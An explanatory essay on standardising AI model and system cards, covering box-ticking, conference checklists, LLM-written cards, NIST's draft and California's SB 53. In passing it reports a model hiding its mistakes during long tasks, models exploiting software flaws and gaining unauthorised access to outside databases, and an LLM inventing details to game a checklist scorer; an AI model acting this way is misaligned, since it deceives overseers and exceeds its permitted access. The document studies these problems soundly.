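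Medicine has the longest record of reporting checklists. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant. Trials in those journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain adequately how researchers concealed treatment assignments (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61) and 1.61 times as likely to explain the sample size. Their total score was 0.68 standard deviations higher, a moderate effect. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, a later review of 177 stroke trials, also linked endorsement to fuller reporting after allowing for the date and the journal's standing. None of the evaluations in the Cochrane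 review was a randomised experiment, so better journals may have been quicker to endorse the checklist, and three of the summary's five authors led the CONSORT group. The comparison with AI is weaker still, because a journal editor can refuse a paper until its authors complete the checklist, while a frontier developer publishes its own card on its own schedule. Randomised trials also follow a fairly stable design, so a checklist from 2001 still fitted most trials ten years later, which is unlikely to be true of any list of AI tests.

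The EU's public template for summaries of training data could allow a better test. Wan and colleagues aligned the Index's data indicators with that template, and they expect scores on them to rise as the legal duty takes effect. If a later edition keeps the same indicators, anyone can check whether openness increased more for training data than for subjects the template doesn't cover, such as usage. A larger rise for training data would be good evidence that the requirement worked. It wouldn't show whether the template or the law behind it caused the rise, because companies became subject to both at once.

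## Recognising and preventing box-ticking

A legal duty to complete a template will probably raise completeness scores, but developers can earn those points with uninformative entries. Box-ticking tends to develop over several releases, through steps that look reasonable to the people taking them, and rarely begins with a decision to mislead.

### How a field becomes a formality

Take an invented field, "Measures against misuse", that one developer completes for four successive models.

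1. **Any wording will do.** For the first model, an engineer writes a page about which attacks got through and what the team changed. The template's author set no conditions for the entry, so one sentence would have satisfied the field just as well.
2. **Lawyers settle on a safe phrase.** Before the second launch, a lawyer points out that a list of successful attacks could turn up in a lawsuit. The entry becomes "We apply multiple layers of safeguards and continually improve them."
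3. **Staff copy the phrase.** The third launch is a week away and the sentence is still true, so nobody reopens it, although the team has replaced most of the safeguards.
4. **Effort moves to what earns points.** An outside group starts ranking developers by the number of fields they complete. The team puts one line in each of six blank fields instead of expanding this one.
5. **What the template leaves out goes unsaid.** Testers have seen the fourth model hide its mistakes during long tasks. The template has no field for this, and the testers don't fill in the form.

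Winecoff and Bogen found support for several of these steps when they reviewed studies of documentation in practice. Companies rarely reward staff for writing documentation, and those who write it often don't benefit from it. When short of time, staff copied text from earlier projects, even when it described a different system. They also left questions blank, and recorded what mattered to them but left out what newcomers would need.

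The evidence about lawyers is less direct. Some practitioners worried that a written list of possible harms could create legal or public relations trouble if outsiders saw it. Others felt unqualified to speculate about how people might use a system, or feared that a list would give readers a false sense of security. An empty entry can therefore come from an honest engineer as well as from an evasive company. Loosely worded fields don't help, because they don't show the engineer what would count as a good answer.

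### What researchers wrote on conference forms

AI conferences have a large public record of researchers filling in forms about their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its possible good and bad effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, but the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. About 10% of papers opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". On average, statements used words like "positive" 4.6 times and words like "negative" 3.6 times, but these counts aren't enough to judge whether the emphasis was fair.

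Authors submitting to NeurIPS in 2020 risked little by writing a poor broader impact statement. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers did not reject papers solely because of the statement. Ethics advisers assessed 13 papers that reviewers had flagged. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. It received more than 9,400 submissions that year (NeurIPS, 2021), so the advisers saw about one paper in 700.

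The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021 and have reworded its question on social impact several times since. At first, authors stated whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts. By 2023 the question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" (Jessica, 2024, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*). The 2024 version dropped that condition and covered both positive and negative impacts. In every version, an author could truthfully answer "yes" after writing one vague sentence, because the question was only whether the discussion existed.

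According to the checklist reproduced in *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about email assistants, the organisers now reject without review any paper that lacks the checklist. Authors must justify each answer in a sentence or two, even "N/A". But "N/A" can mean either that the question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available, so readers depend on the justification to tell which.

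Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested how easily authors could game the checklist. Their assistant, built on GPT-4, compared each answer with the paper and scored it, and authors submitted 234 papers. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the justifications, with three attempts and feedback after each, while leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriter had invented a hardware description in one case and a placeholder web address for the code in another, and the assistant gave both full marks. Anyone who tried the link would have caught the second. A current model would probably check answers better than GPT-4, but it would also be better at inventing convincing justifications.

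Many answers to a similar checklist at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, were careless. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 answers in the 2025 checklists of 3,214 papers. They rated 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers as poor or in bad faith because the explanations were brief or empty. Answers contradicted each other in 6% of checklists, and 53% of authors dismissed the possible risks or social effects of their work.

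The contradictions are the firmest of these findings. Length is only a rough measure of quality, since "We had no human participants" is short but adequate, and some papers on grammar may have no risk worth naming. A minimum word count, which Jinnath and Zhao recommend, therefore seems unlikely to help much. When authors revised a justification after feedback from Goldberg's assistant, they more than doubled its length over half the time, but the assistant gave higher scores to only 13% of the revised answers, compared with 7% of those left unchanged.

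Authors may also have an incentive to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may be able to answer "yes" truthfully more often, but some authors had given the same answer to every question.

### Reminders while developers write

Model cards show the same gap between mentioning a topic and addressing it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model documents against 22 questions based on the 2019 card. About 35% included some discussion of ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% described a process for reducing the problem, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model", but didn't say what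 it counted as demographic data or whether it had tested the result.

Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, was much more useful. Nvidia warned that the model might fail in dark lighting and on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden, so someone choosing software for a car-park camera could take those limits into account.

Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, a tool that shows the sections of the model card beside a developer's code. It explains each section, gives examples, and warns the developer before export if any section is empty. In a trial with 16 people, three of the eight who used the tool and none of the eight who didn't added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs.

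That is encouraging but weak evidence. If the tool had no effect, and three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, the chance that all three would land in the tool group is

(8 × 7 × 6) / (16 × 15 × 14) = 0.1.

The researchers also concede that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, since they had just told every participant about model cards. They planted three inconsistencies between the documentation and the code. The group using the tool fixed 9 out of a possible 24 and the other group fixed 10, so the tool seems to have led people to write about more topics without making their documentation more accurate. The tool warns only about blank sections, so a single vague sentence clears the warning.

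### Cards written by language models

A language model can now write that sentence for a developer. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) removed the cards of 48 popular models on Hugging Face and had a language model write new ones from the remaining files and related papers. They instructed it to mark a section "Insufficient information" when the sources did not contain the answer. The table shows how many of the 48 cards had nothing in selected sections.

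| Section | Empty in the original cards | Empty in the generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of test data | 36 | 20 |
| Preparation of training data | 20 | 7 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Recommendations to users | 3 | 11 |

The generator did best on technical steps that researchers describe in papers, and worse on licences and advice to users, which the developers may have put only in the card. Neither version included much about results for combinations of groups, which the 2019 card was meant to include.

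A panel of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 generated cards and usually one faulty section in each of the others, though nobody checked these results by hand. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source. In about 23% of cases, the generator filled a gap with what Toma and colleagues call "plausible but unverifiable statements".

They had also built a tool to rearrange existing cards under standard headings, with instructions to add nothing. It still added or distorted information about the intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, usually with a generic list such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In 10 cards it pasted the template's instructions into the ethics section.

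*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a system that fills blank fields from the cards of similar models, treating intended use and limitations as properties those models share. But a limitation borrowed from a similar model would, almost by definition, also fit a rival's card. Two language model judges rated the system's cards slightly above human-written ones (4.33 to 4.29 and 4.46 to 4.33, out of 5), but two groups of human raters preferred the human-written cards (3.98 to 3.74 and 3.50 to 3.32).

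Language models also struggle most with the fields that need judgement. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote cards from research papers alone. On subjects such as model details, they typically completed more than 70% of the fields filled in the reference cards, but on ethics and maintenance they completed less than half. Coverage was a poor guide to quality. Two models completed similar shares of the fields in the reference model cards, 73% and 79%, but scored 3.94 and 4.55 out of 5 for quality.

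All this makes a completed form weaker evidence of care than it used to be. Early users of one detailed dataset template spent two to three hours filling it in, according to Winecoff and Bogen, so a finished one showed at least that somebody had spent an afternoon on it. Suppose that half of developers are careful, and that without AI 95% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones complete a certain field. The chance that a completed field comes from a careful developer is

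(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76.

If language models raise the rate at which careless developers fill in the field to 95%, the chance that a completed field came from a careful developer falls to 0.5, and the reader learns nothing from seeing it filled in. The figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. A developer can still use software to draft a good card, so reviewers have to look at what the entry contains.

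### Signs a reviewer can look for

Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer who sees one should ask the developer about it.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The entry would fit a rival's model | Put a competitor's name in the entry and see if it is still true | Models do share some limitations |
| The text matches the last release | Compare the two documents with software | Nothing relevant has changed |
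| Two entries contradict each other | Read related fields side by side | Staff updated only one of them |
| "N/A" for something the model does | Try the product | Staff understood the field differently |
| The entry repeats the template's instructions | Search for the template's wording | Someone left in a placeholder |
| A link replaces the answer | Open it and look for the answer | The linked document has an answer that still holds |
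| All the results are favourable | Look for a test that changed a decision | The tests went well |

Copied text is most suspicious when something else has changed. If a company announces new safeguards but its documentation describes them in the same words as last year, either the announcement or the documentation is probably wrong. It is also common for documents to link to a source without summarising its main points. In Bhat and colleagues' sample, 45 of the 132 documents did this with an academic paper.

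### Would a minimum help or hurt?

Fixed fields make these problems easier to see, because a blank field is more noticeable than a topic missing from a long system card. Bhat and colleagues could count missing mitigation processes only because they had a list of questions to check.

A minimum also raises the weakest documents if somebody enforces it. In 2020 NeurIPS told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could write that an impact statement did not apply, yet about 75% of theory papers included one. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors across the conference had used the requirement to investigate ethical problems thoroughly. Hugging Face, by contrast, only encourages model cards, and those that Bhat and colleagues sampled there contained about as much information, on average, as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards.

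A standard template could lead companies that now publish far more than it requires to cut back to the minimum. A long system card takes staff time and gives critics material. Once an official list exists, a company's lawyers can describe everything beyond it as optional, and a rival that publishes only the listed items will get the same completeness score. The organisers' guidance for the NeurIPS statements included a 191-word example, and the statements averaged 169 words. Authors may have taken the example as a target. But OpenAI wrote 4,337 words, so a minimum need not restrain anyone who wants to write more.

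Recent practice among frontier developers doesn't show whether a standard template leads companies to disclose only the minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice and still publish long system cards, but the EU form is confidential, so it couldn't replace a public card. OpenAI and Meta had also stopped disclosing some things by 2025, when there was no common public minimum, so companies evidently have other reasons to cut back.

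A minimum therefore seems worth having, with one safeguard. Developers could list anything their previous document covered that the new one omits, and give a reason for each omission, so that readers could at least see when coverage shrinks.

### Rewording a field

A template's author can prevent many empty entries by wording fields more precisely. Here are two invented answers to the instruction "Describe your measures against misuse."

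> Developer A: We apply multiple layers of safeguards and continually improve them.

> Developer B: In May, outside testers made 60 requests for help with attacking computer networks, and nine got past our safeguards. We retrained the filter, but in June two of the same requests still got through. Both took an expert several hours, so we released the model. Our head of security approved this on 3 July.

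Both satisfy the instruction, though only B's would help a customer decide anything. The author could replace it with this:

> Give the number of harmful requests that outside testers made, the number that succeeded against the released version, and the date. Name something you changed as a result, or explain why you changed nothing. State who approved the release despite the remaining failures. If no outsiders tested the safeguards, write "not tested", the reason, and the date by which outsiders will test them.

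Developer A's sentence contains no number, date or decision, so a clerk with no knowledge of computer security could send it back. But A could still answer that outsiders made ten requests in May, that none succeeded, and that nothing needed changing. If the requests were easy, this answer would be true but nearly useless. The next draft of the template might require the testers' names, the hours they spent and who chose the requests. Each addition makes the form longer, so it is sensible to stop once a developer would have to lie to give an empty answer.

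Other fields can be tightened in the same way:

| Usual field | Entry that would fit almost any model | Tighter field |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Researchers, developers and businesses" | Name a use you decided not to support, and explain why |
| Known limitations | "May produce inaccurate output" | Name the three tasks in your tests with the highest failure rates, and give the rates |
| Training data | "Public and licensed data" | Name the five largest sources and the share of the data from each |
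| Monitoring | "We monitor use continuously" | Give the date of the last review and the number of accounts you closed after it |

Winecoff and Bogen suggest documenting concrete properties, such as whether a dataset contains personal information, because speculation about harm depends heavily on who is writing. They also warn that tightly structured entries can oversimplify a risk. A number should therefore come with a sentence or two explaining the decision that followed from it.

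When developers leave a field unfilled, the template should make them choose between "does not apply", "not tested" and "withheld" and give a reason, instead of accepting a single "N/A". It should also end with an open section for risks that no field covers, where developers must report a finding or state that they had none.

### Spot checks by outsiders

Tighter wording encourages precise entries, but someone still has to check that they are true. The checker should choose which entries to check after the developer has submitted the form, and should see the original records behind them. The checker should also disclose what access they had, as the Audit Cards proposal recommends for testers.

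A few checks go a long way. If 4 of a form's 40 entries are false and the checker picks 5 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.43.

Ten checks would raise the chance of finding at least one false entry to about 70%. A developer that made four false entries in each of three releases would have about an 81% chance of being caught with only five checks per release. The checker should include the entries that would do the most damage if false, even though this makes the sample less random. These checks don't catch entries that are true but uninformative.

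### Filling in the form without knowing the model

A template's author can find the fields that still allow true but empty entries by asking someone who knows nothing about a model to complete the whole form. A language model without that knowledge can also do this in minutes. Reviewers then see these entries mixed with real ones and mark which they would accept.

One way to test a template is to have someone who doesn't know the model fill it in, then see which entries reviewers accept. If they accept an entry that would be true of almost any model, the template's author should rewrite that field. If they accept an invented figure, the wording may be fine, but the developer must keep records that an outsider can check. Fields that the person has to leave blank can stay as they are.

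One way to spot box-ticking is to ask whether someone who knows nothing about the model could fill in a field convincingly. Three fields from the EU's Model Documentation Form show how this test might work. For intended uses, that person could list coding, translation and customer support and be right about most frontier models, so the field needs rewriting. For training compute, they would have to invent a figure, and only a check would expose it. For energy use, they could write that the cloud supplier had withheld its data. A better version of that field would require the supplier's name and the date the developer requested the figures.

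A field can be useful even if a stranger could guess its entry. A buyer still needs confirmation that a model reads text, for example. The guessing test matters most for fields that should distinguish one model from another, and the reviewers should include someone who would use the entries. In the AdaQE-CG study, the higher marks for borrowed entries came from language models acting as judges.

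## Keeping a template current and getting it adopted

A precisely worded field can still go out of date. If a template asks for the score on a particular test and next year's models all score 99%, staff will keep filling in the field correctly, but readers will learn nothing from it.

### Why templates age

Developers replace models faster than committees write documents. NIST took ten months to turn its September 2025 outline into a full draft. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic published system cards for three successive versions of Fable and Mythos. A template that takes a committee a year or more to approve will therefore reflect models that most customers have stopped using.

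Tests also stop distinguishing between models, as the easier format of the virology test did when OpenAI's o3 and o1 tied on it. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3 leaves its successor almost no room to improve, so a compulsory row for that test would soon hold nearly identical scores.

The risks a template needs to cover also change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how dangers that were hypothetical a year earlier have since been documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A template written in 2024 might well have asked whether a model could help a human attacker, but its author had less reason to ask how often the model itself had broken into outside systems during testing.

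Fields for the name, version, release date and licence rarely need revising, so a template's author can leave most of the core unchanged and concentrate on the fields for tests and risks.

### Versions, owners and review dates

Each template needs a version number, and each document should state which version it follows. A sensible rule is to change the whole number only when old and new entries are no longer comparable, and the decimal when a revision only clarifies the wording.

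Someone also has to own the template, with the staff and authority to retire a field. Amironesei and Dunietz state that NIST does not expect to maintain its draft after handing it to a standards committee. The draft also doesn't require anyone to revise a profile, so a cybersecurity profile could become outdated without anyone being at fault. A company adopting a profile should check who owns it and when they last changed it.

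Printing a fixed review date in the template stops the owner from putting off the review. A yearly review seems about right, with an earlier one if several developers start reporting a risk that the template doesn't cover. Fields that name a particular test could also carry an expiry date, so a test that is no longer useful would be dropped by default instead of staying until the owner decides to remove it.

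NIST's division into a base template and profiles suits regular updates, because the owner of a profile can replace it every year while the base stays the same. Readers could then follow trends over several years, which is difficult with the Foundation Model Transparency Index because its indicators change.

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations publish a machine-readable copy of each document beside the one for people. Where an entry can't be broken into structured values, free text can sit under a broad machine-readable heading such as "intended use". With such copies, software can convert many old documents when the template changes, though not all of their contents:

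| Change in the template | What happens to an old entry |
|---|---|
| A field gets a new name | Software copies the entry across |
| Two categories become one | Software combines them |
| Eight size ranges become sixteen | The old entry keeps its wider range, because software can't tell which half applies |
| "Robustness" splits into resistance to attack and steadiness in new conditions | A person has to reread the entry and divide it |
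| The template gains a field | Software marks it "not asked in version 1", since a blank would look like an omission |
| The template drops a field | The entry stays in the archived copy |

Test scores need different treatment because software cannot work out what an old model would have scored on a new test. The developer can run both tests on a couple of models before retiring the old test. Suppose its last two models score 96% and 97% on the old test and 41% and 58% on the new one. Readers would learn that models one point apart on the old test are 17 points apart on the new one, and they could compare later scores with both models. This takes extra computing and works only while the old models are still running, so the template should require it at the changeover.

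### What 1.58 million model cards reveal about a template

A template's owner could also look for gaps in it by reading what developers already write. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, used software to do this for the templates in NIST's September 2025 outline. They collected 1,576,152 model cards from Hugging Face as of 22 December 2025. About a third of the site's 2,305,649 models had no card, compared with more than half in October 2022.

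They first compared headings in three small samples: 16 cards spaced evenly down the ranking by downloads, cards for the 39 most downloaded or most liked models, and cards for 92 models with between one and 100,000 downloads. A heading counted as a match if at least a quarter of its length overlapped with a heading in NIST's template, and a card passed if it had at least one match. On the model template, 54% of the cards for the most popular models passed, compared with 35% of the 92. Matching headings by how many letters would have to change to turn one into the other gave 44% and 29%.

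Bajcsy and Keyrouz's figures don't support their conclusion that a typical card could improve by 15 to 20%. The figures measure how many more of the popular cards had at least one matching heading, which is a very weak test, and not how much any card could improve. The samples are also small. The 19-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 37 points, and the interval for the 14-point gap includes zero.

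The researchers then ranked the cards in each sample by how many words they shared with NIST's templates and compared that ranking with the ranking by downloads. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.33 for the 92 cards, 0.31 for the 16, and −0.04 for the most popular models. Squaring 0.33 gives about 0.11, so word overlap accounts for about a ninth of the variation in download rank among the 92 cards. With only 16 cards, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

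Bajcsy and Keyrouz found no link between documentation and downloads among popular models, and took this as a sign that all their developers had documented them adequately. It is at least as likely that people choose famous models for their performance, regardless of the card. The weak link among other models also has ordinary possible explanations. Longer cards share more words with any template, and companies with many users can afford to write longer cards. A 2022 Hugging Face experiment tested the link directly by changing cards and tracking downloads, with mixed results.

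To find what the template lacked, the researchers counted every word in all the cards. NIST's templates used 305 different words and the cards 841,220, with 277 in common. Terms like "organizations" and "performance" were more common in NIST's templates, while "mixed", "precision", "log" and "NaN" were more common in the cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the template's authors write in abstract terms, while developers write about getting a model to run. They recommend that NIST add detail on metrics, types of licence and links to further information. These recommendations are reasonable, but they don't depend on the word count.

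The word counts can be misleading. The two most frequent words in the cards are "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's template prints "More Information Needed" in fields that a developer leaves blank. The study also lists 28 words from NIST's templates that reportedly appear in no card. They include "which", "number" and "available", which almost certainly appear somewhere in more than a million documents. A processing step must have removed them, so the presence of "reliability" and "robustness" on the same list is not reliable evidence that the cards omit those words.

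Bajcsy and Keyrouz say they use "best practices" to mean common practices, which is the study's main weakness as a basis for disclosure rules. Developers tend to leave out what is tedious to measure or embarrassing to admit, and a template exists largely to get those things written down. A template owner who followed common practice in 2022 would have dropped the sections on limitations and environmental impact, because few developers filled them in.

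The count also gives every card the same weight. In the evenly spaced sample, the top model had more than 148 million downloads, while the next documented one had 102 downloads. Common practice on Hugging Face therefore mostly reflects how people document models that hardly anyone uses. Most frontier developers also publish their cards elsewhere.

The method could still help find some missing fields. If several developers add the same heading without being asked, the template probably needs a field for it, though a topic that everyone leaves out may need one just as much. A search limited to frontier documents would have turned up OpenAI's section on metagaming. Downloading the whole collection took 18 days and counting the words took about 32 hours on a laptop, so a template's owner could repeat a smaller version every few months. Bajcsy and Keyrouz think that a person still has to approve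 each change, and they don't yet know how to automate that step. Their comparison already needs redoing, because NIST replaced the outline with a new draft three months after they published.

### NIST's route to an international standard

NIST calls its document a "zero draft", meaning a proposal thorough enough for a standards committee to start from. NIST launched the project in March 2025 because standards bodies were too slow for AI and too few kinds of people took part in them. According to its project page, the agency chooses a topic with outside advice, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it after comments, and submits it to a standards body.

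Comments on the July 2026 draft closed on 16 September, and the project page describes the next revision as "possibly final". As of early December, NIST doesn't appear to have published that revision or submitted anything. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST may still use late comments in its contributions to the committees.

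The finished document will go to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector. INCITS/AI represents the United States on SC 42, the AI standards subcommittee run jointly by the international bodies ISO and IEC, and must decide whether to propose the document there as a new project. If SC 42 accepts it, the members will negotiate the text, and Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many".

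The text could change a lot before it becomes a standard. Members who want stricter rules might turn some recommendations into requirements, and members who want no rules might turn some requirements into recommendations. Even if INCITS/AI proposed the document early in 2027 and SC 42 needed only two years, the standard would not appear until 2029. A developer can use the draft in the meantime, but should record the date of the version it followed.

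### Ways to bring developers in

A published standard has no effect until someone uses it, and developers have different reasons to do so under each route.

| Route | Example | Why a developer would take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | NIST's draft, if SC 42 adopts it | It saves work, and the developer can advertise conformity | Developers can ignore it |
| Industry body | The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers | Members help write the rules | Members can keep out fields they dislike |
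| Code of practice | The EU's Code | Signing makes it easier to show compliance with a law | Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did |
| Buyers' demands | A profile that a group of hospitals requires | The developer may lose a contract | Each buyer may write its own list |
| Law | California's SB 53 | The state can impose penalties | Amendments take time, and lobbying can narrow the law |

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, belongs with the industry bodies. Allison-Hope and Wallace present its disclosure recommendations as a step towards more consistent and comparable reporting. Industry bodies can move quickly because they need to persuade only their own members, but they are poorly suited to deciding how much a company must admit about its failures.

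Buyers are probably the most neglected route. One hospital has little leverage over OpenAI, but a national government or a large cloud company has plenty, and it needs no new law to use it. An invented contract clause might read:

> For each model version it supplies, the seller will provide a document that conforms to version 2 of the health profile, at least 14 days before the version goes live. The seller will mark any entry it withholds and give the reason.

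The clause works only because it refers to a profile that someone else has already written. If every buyer drafted its own questions, a developer would have to answer dozens of overlapping lists, and buyers could not compare what they learned. Standards and contracts therefore depend on each other, as do standards and laws.

### SB 53, a law without a form

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, sets out what a developer must publish with each new or substantially modified model:

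- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

All of that would fit on half a page. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer may put everything in its system card, so Anthropic and Google can both comply without making their cards more alike.

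The law is stricter about withheld material. A developer may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal. This in effect requires the "withheld, because" entry that NIST's draft lacks. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for honest and reasonable mistakes.

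Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any significant change within 30 days. A template's owner could adopt the same timetable.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's open form, arguing that rigid technical rules would be premature because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. That is a good argument against fixing the tests, but a weaker one against fixing the order of the sections or requiring the number of questions beside each score. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws since passed in New York and Illinois that are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds much the same elements in state and international rules and calls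 them an emerging global baseline. Agreement on what companies must cover could make it easier to agree on a layout later.

The Carnegie report's summary, published on 10 November 2026, doesn't recommend a common format. Ziosi and coauthors treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the choices California has to make early, and they warn that acting too soon could entrench policies that don't work. Their summary gives more weight to better testing, fuller incident reports and AI systems that automate AI research. The report has a layered structure, with an overview for general readers and chapter introductions that give the main argument to people who won't read the details.

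California may get a common layout another way. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards. If SC 42 adopted a documentation standard, developers would presumably have to address it in their frameworks without any change to the law, although they could say they had chosen not to follow it. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that the state has also passed laws setting what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. Auditors who examine several companies would have reason to want the records in the same order.

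### What industry wants and what it fears

Amironesei and Dunietz report that many groups, "most notably from industry", told NIST that a standard would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and read documentation. The saving is probably largest for small companies, which have no documentation team and could start from a ready-made template, as the ANSI notice also points out. Frontier developers already have such teams, so they would gain mainly because customers could assess their models faster.

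Richards (2025), commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce on NIST's outline, supports a voluntary standard and agrees that public documentation could benefit from more standardisation. He also asks for less prescriptive language so that each organisation can adapt its documents. These aims conflict, because cards differ as a result of organisations being free to adapt them. A standard can meet both aims only if it is strict about a few fields and flexible about the rest.

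To protect trade secrets, Richards asks NIST to leave out the types of algorithm, the number of parameters, and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). This worry seems small as long as the standard is voluntary. The July 2026 draft still mentions hyperparameters, but only as possible content for an optional field. The worry would grow if a law or a large buyer made that field compulsory. For the number of parameters, a range like the one on the EU's form would be a reasonable compromise.

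His concern about training data is harder to dismiss. Richards warns that detailed lists of datasets could breach licences and contracts and expose companies to lawsuits. These are real risks for a developer. But if a company trained on books without permission, a list of its sources would show whose work it used, which is why the company fears the list and the authors want it. Template writers have no duty to take the company's side. If a contract forbids naming a supplier, the developer can mark the entry as withheld and cite the contract.

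Filling in a form would be little work for a frontier developer. A small firm that releases 50 adapted models a year, however, would spend about 33 hours on cards even if each took only 40 minutes, and more if it had to revise every card. A template could let such a firm write one full document and list only the differences for each variant, as the EU already allows for companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

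Companies also disagree about binding rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. By the final version, legislators had removed the independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The best reason for caution is the risk of early lock-in, since a committee that standardized the wrong tests in 2026 might need years to remove them. Expiry dates and replaceable profiles would reduce that risk a good deal. Delay also risks lock-in, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have their own layout, and every release gives their staff and customers another reason to keep it.
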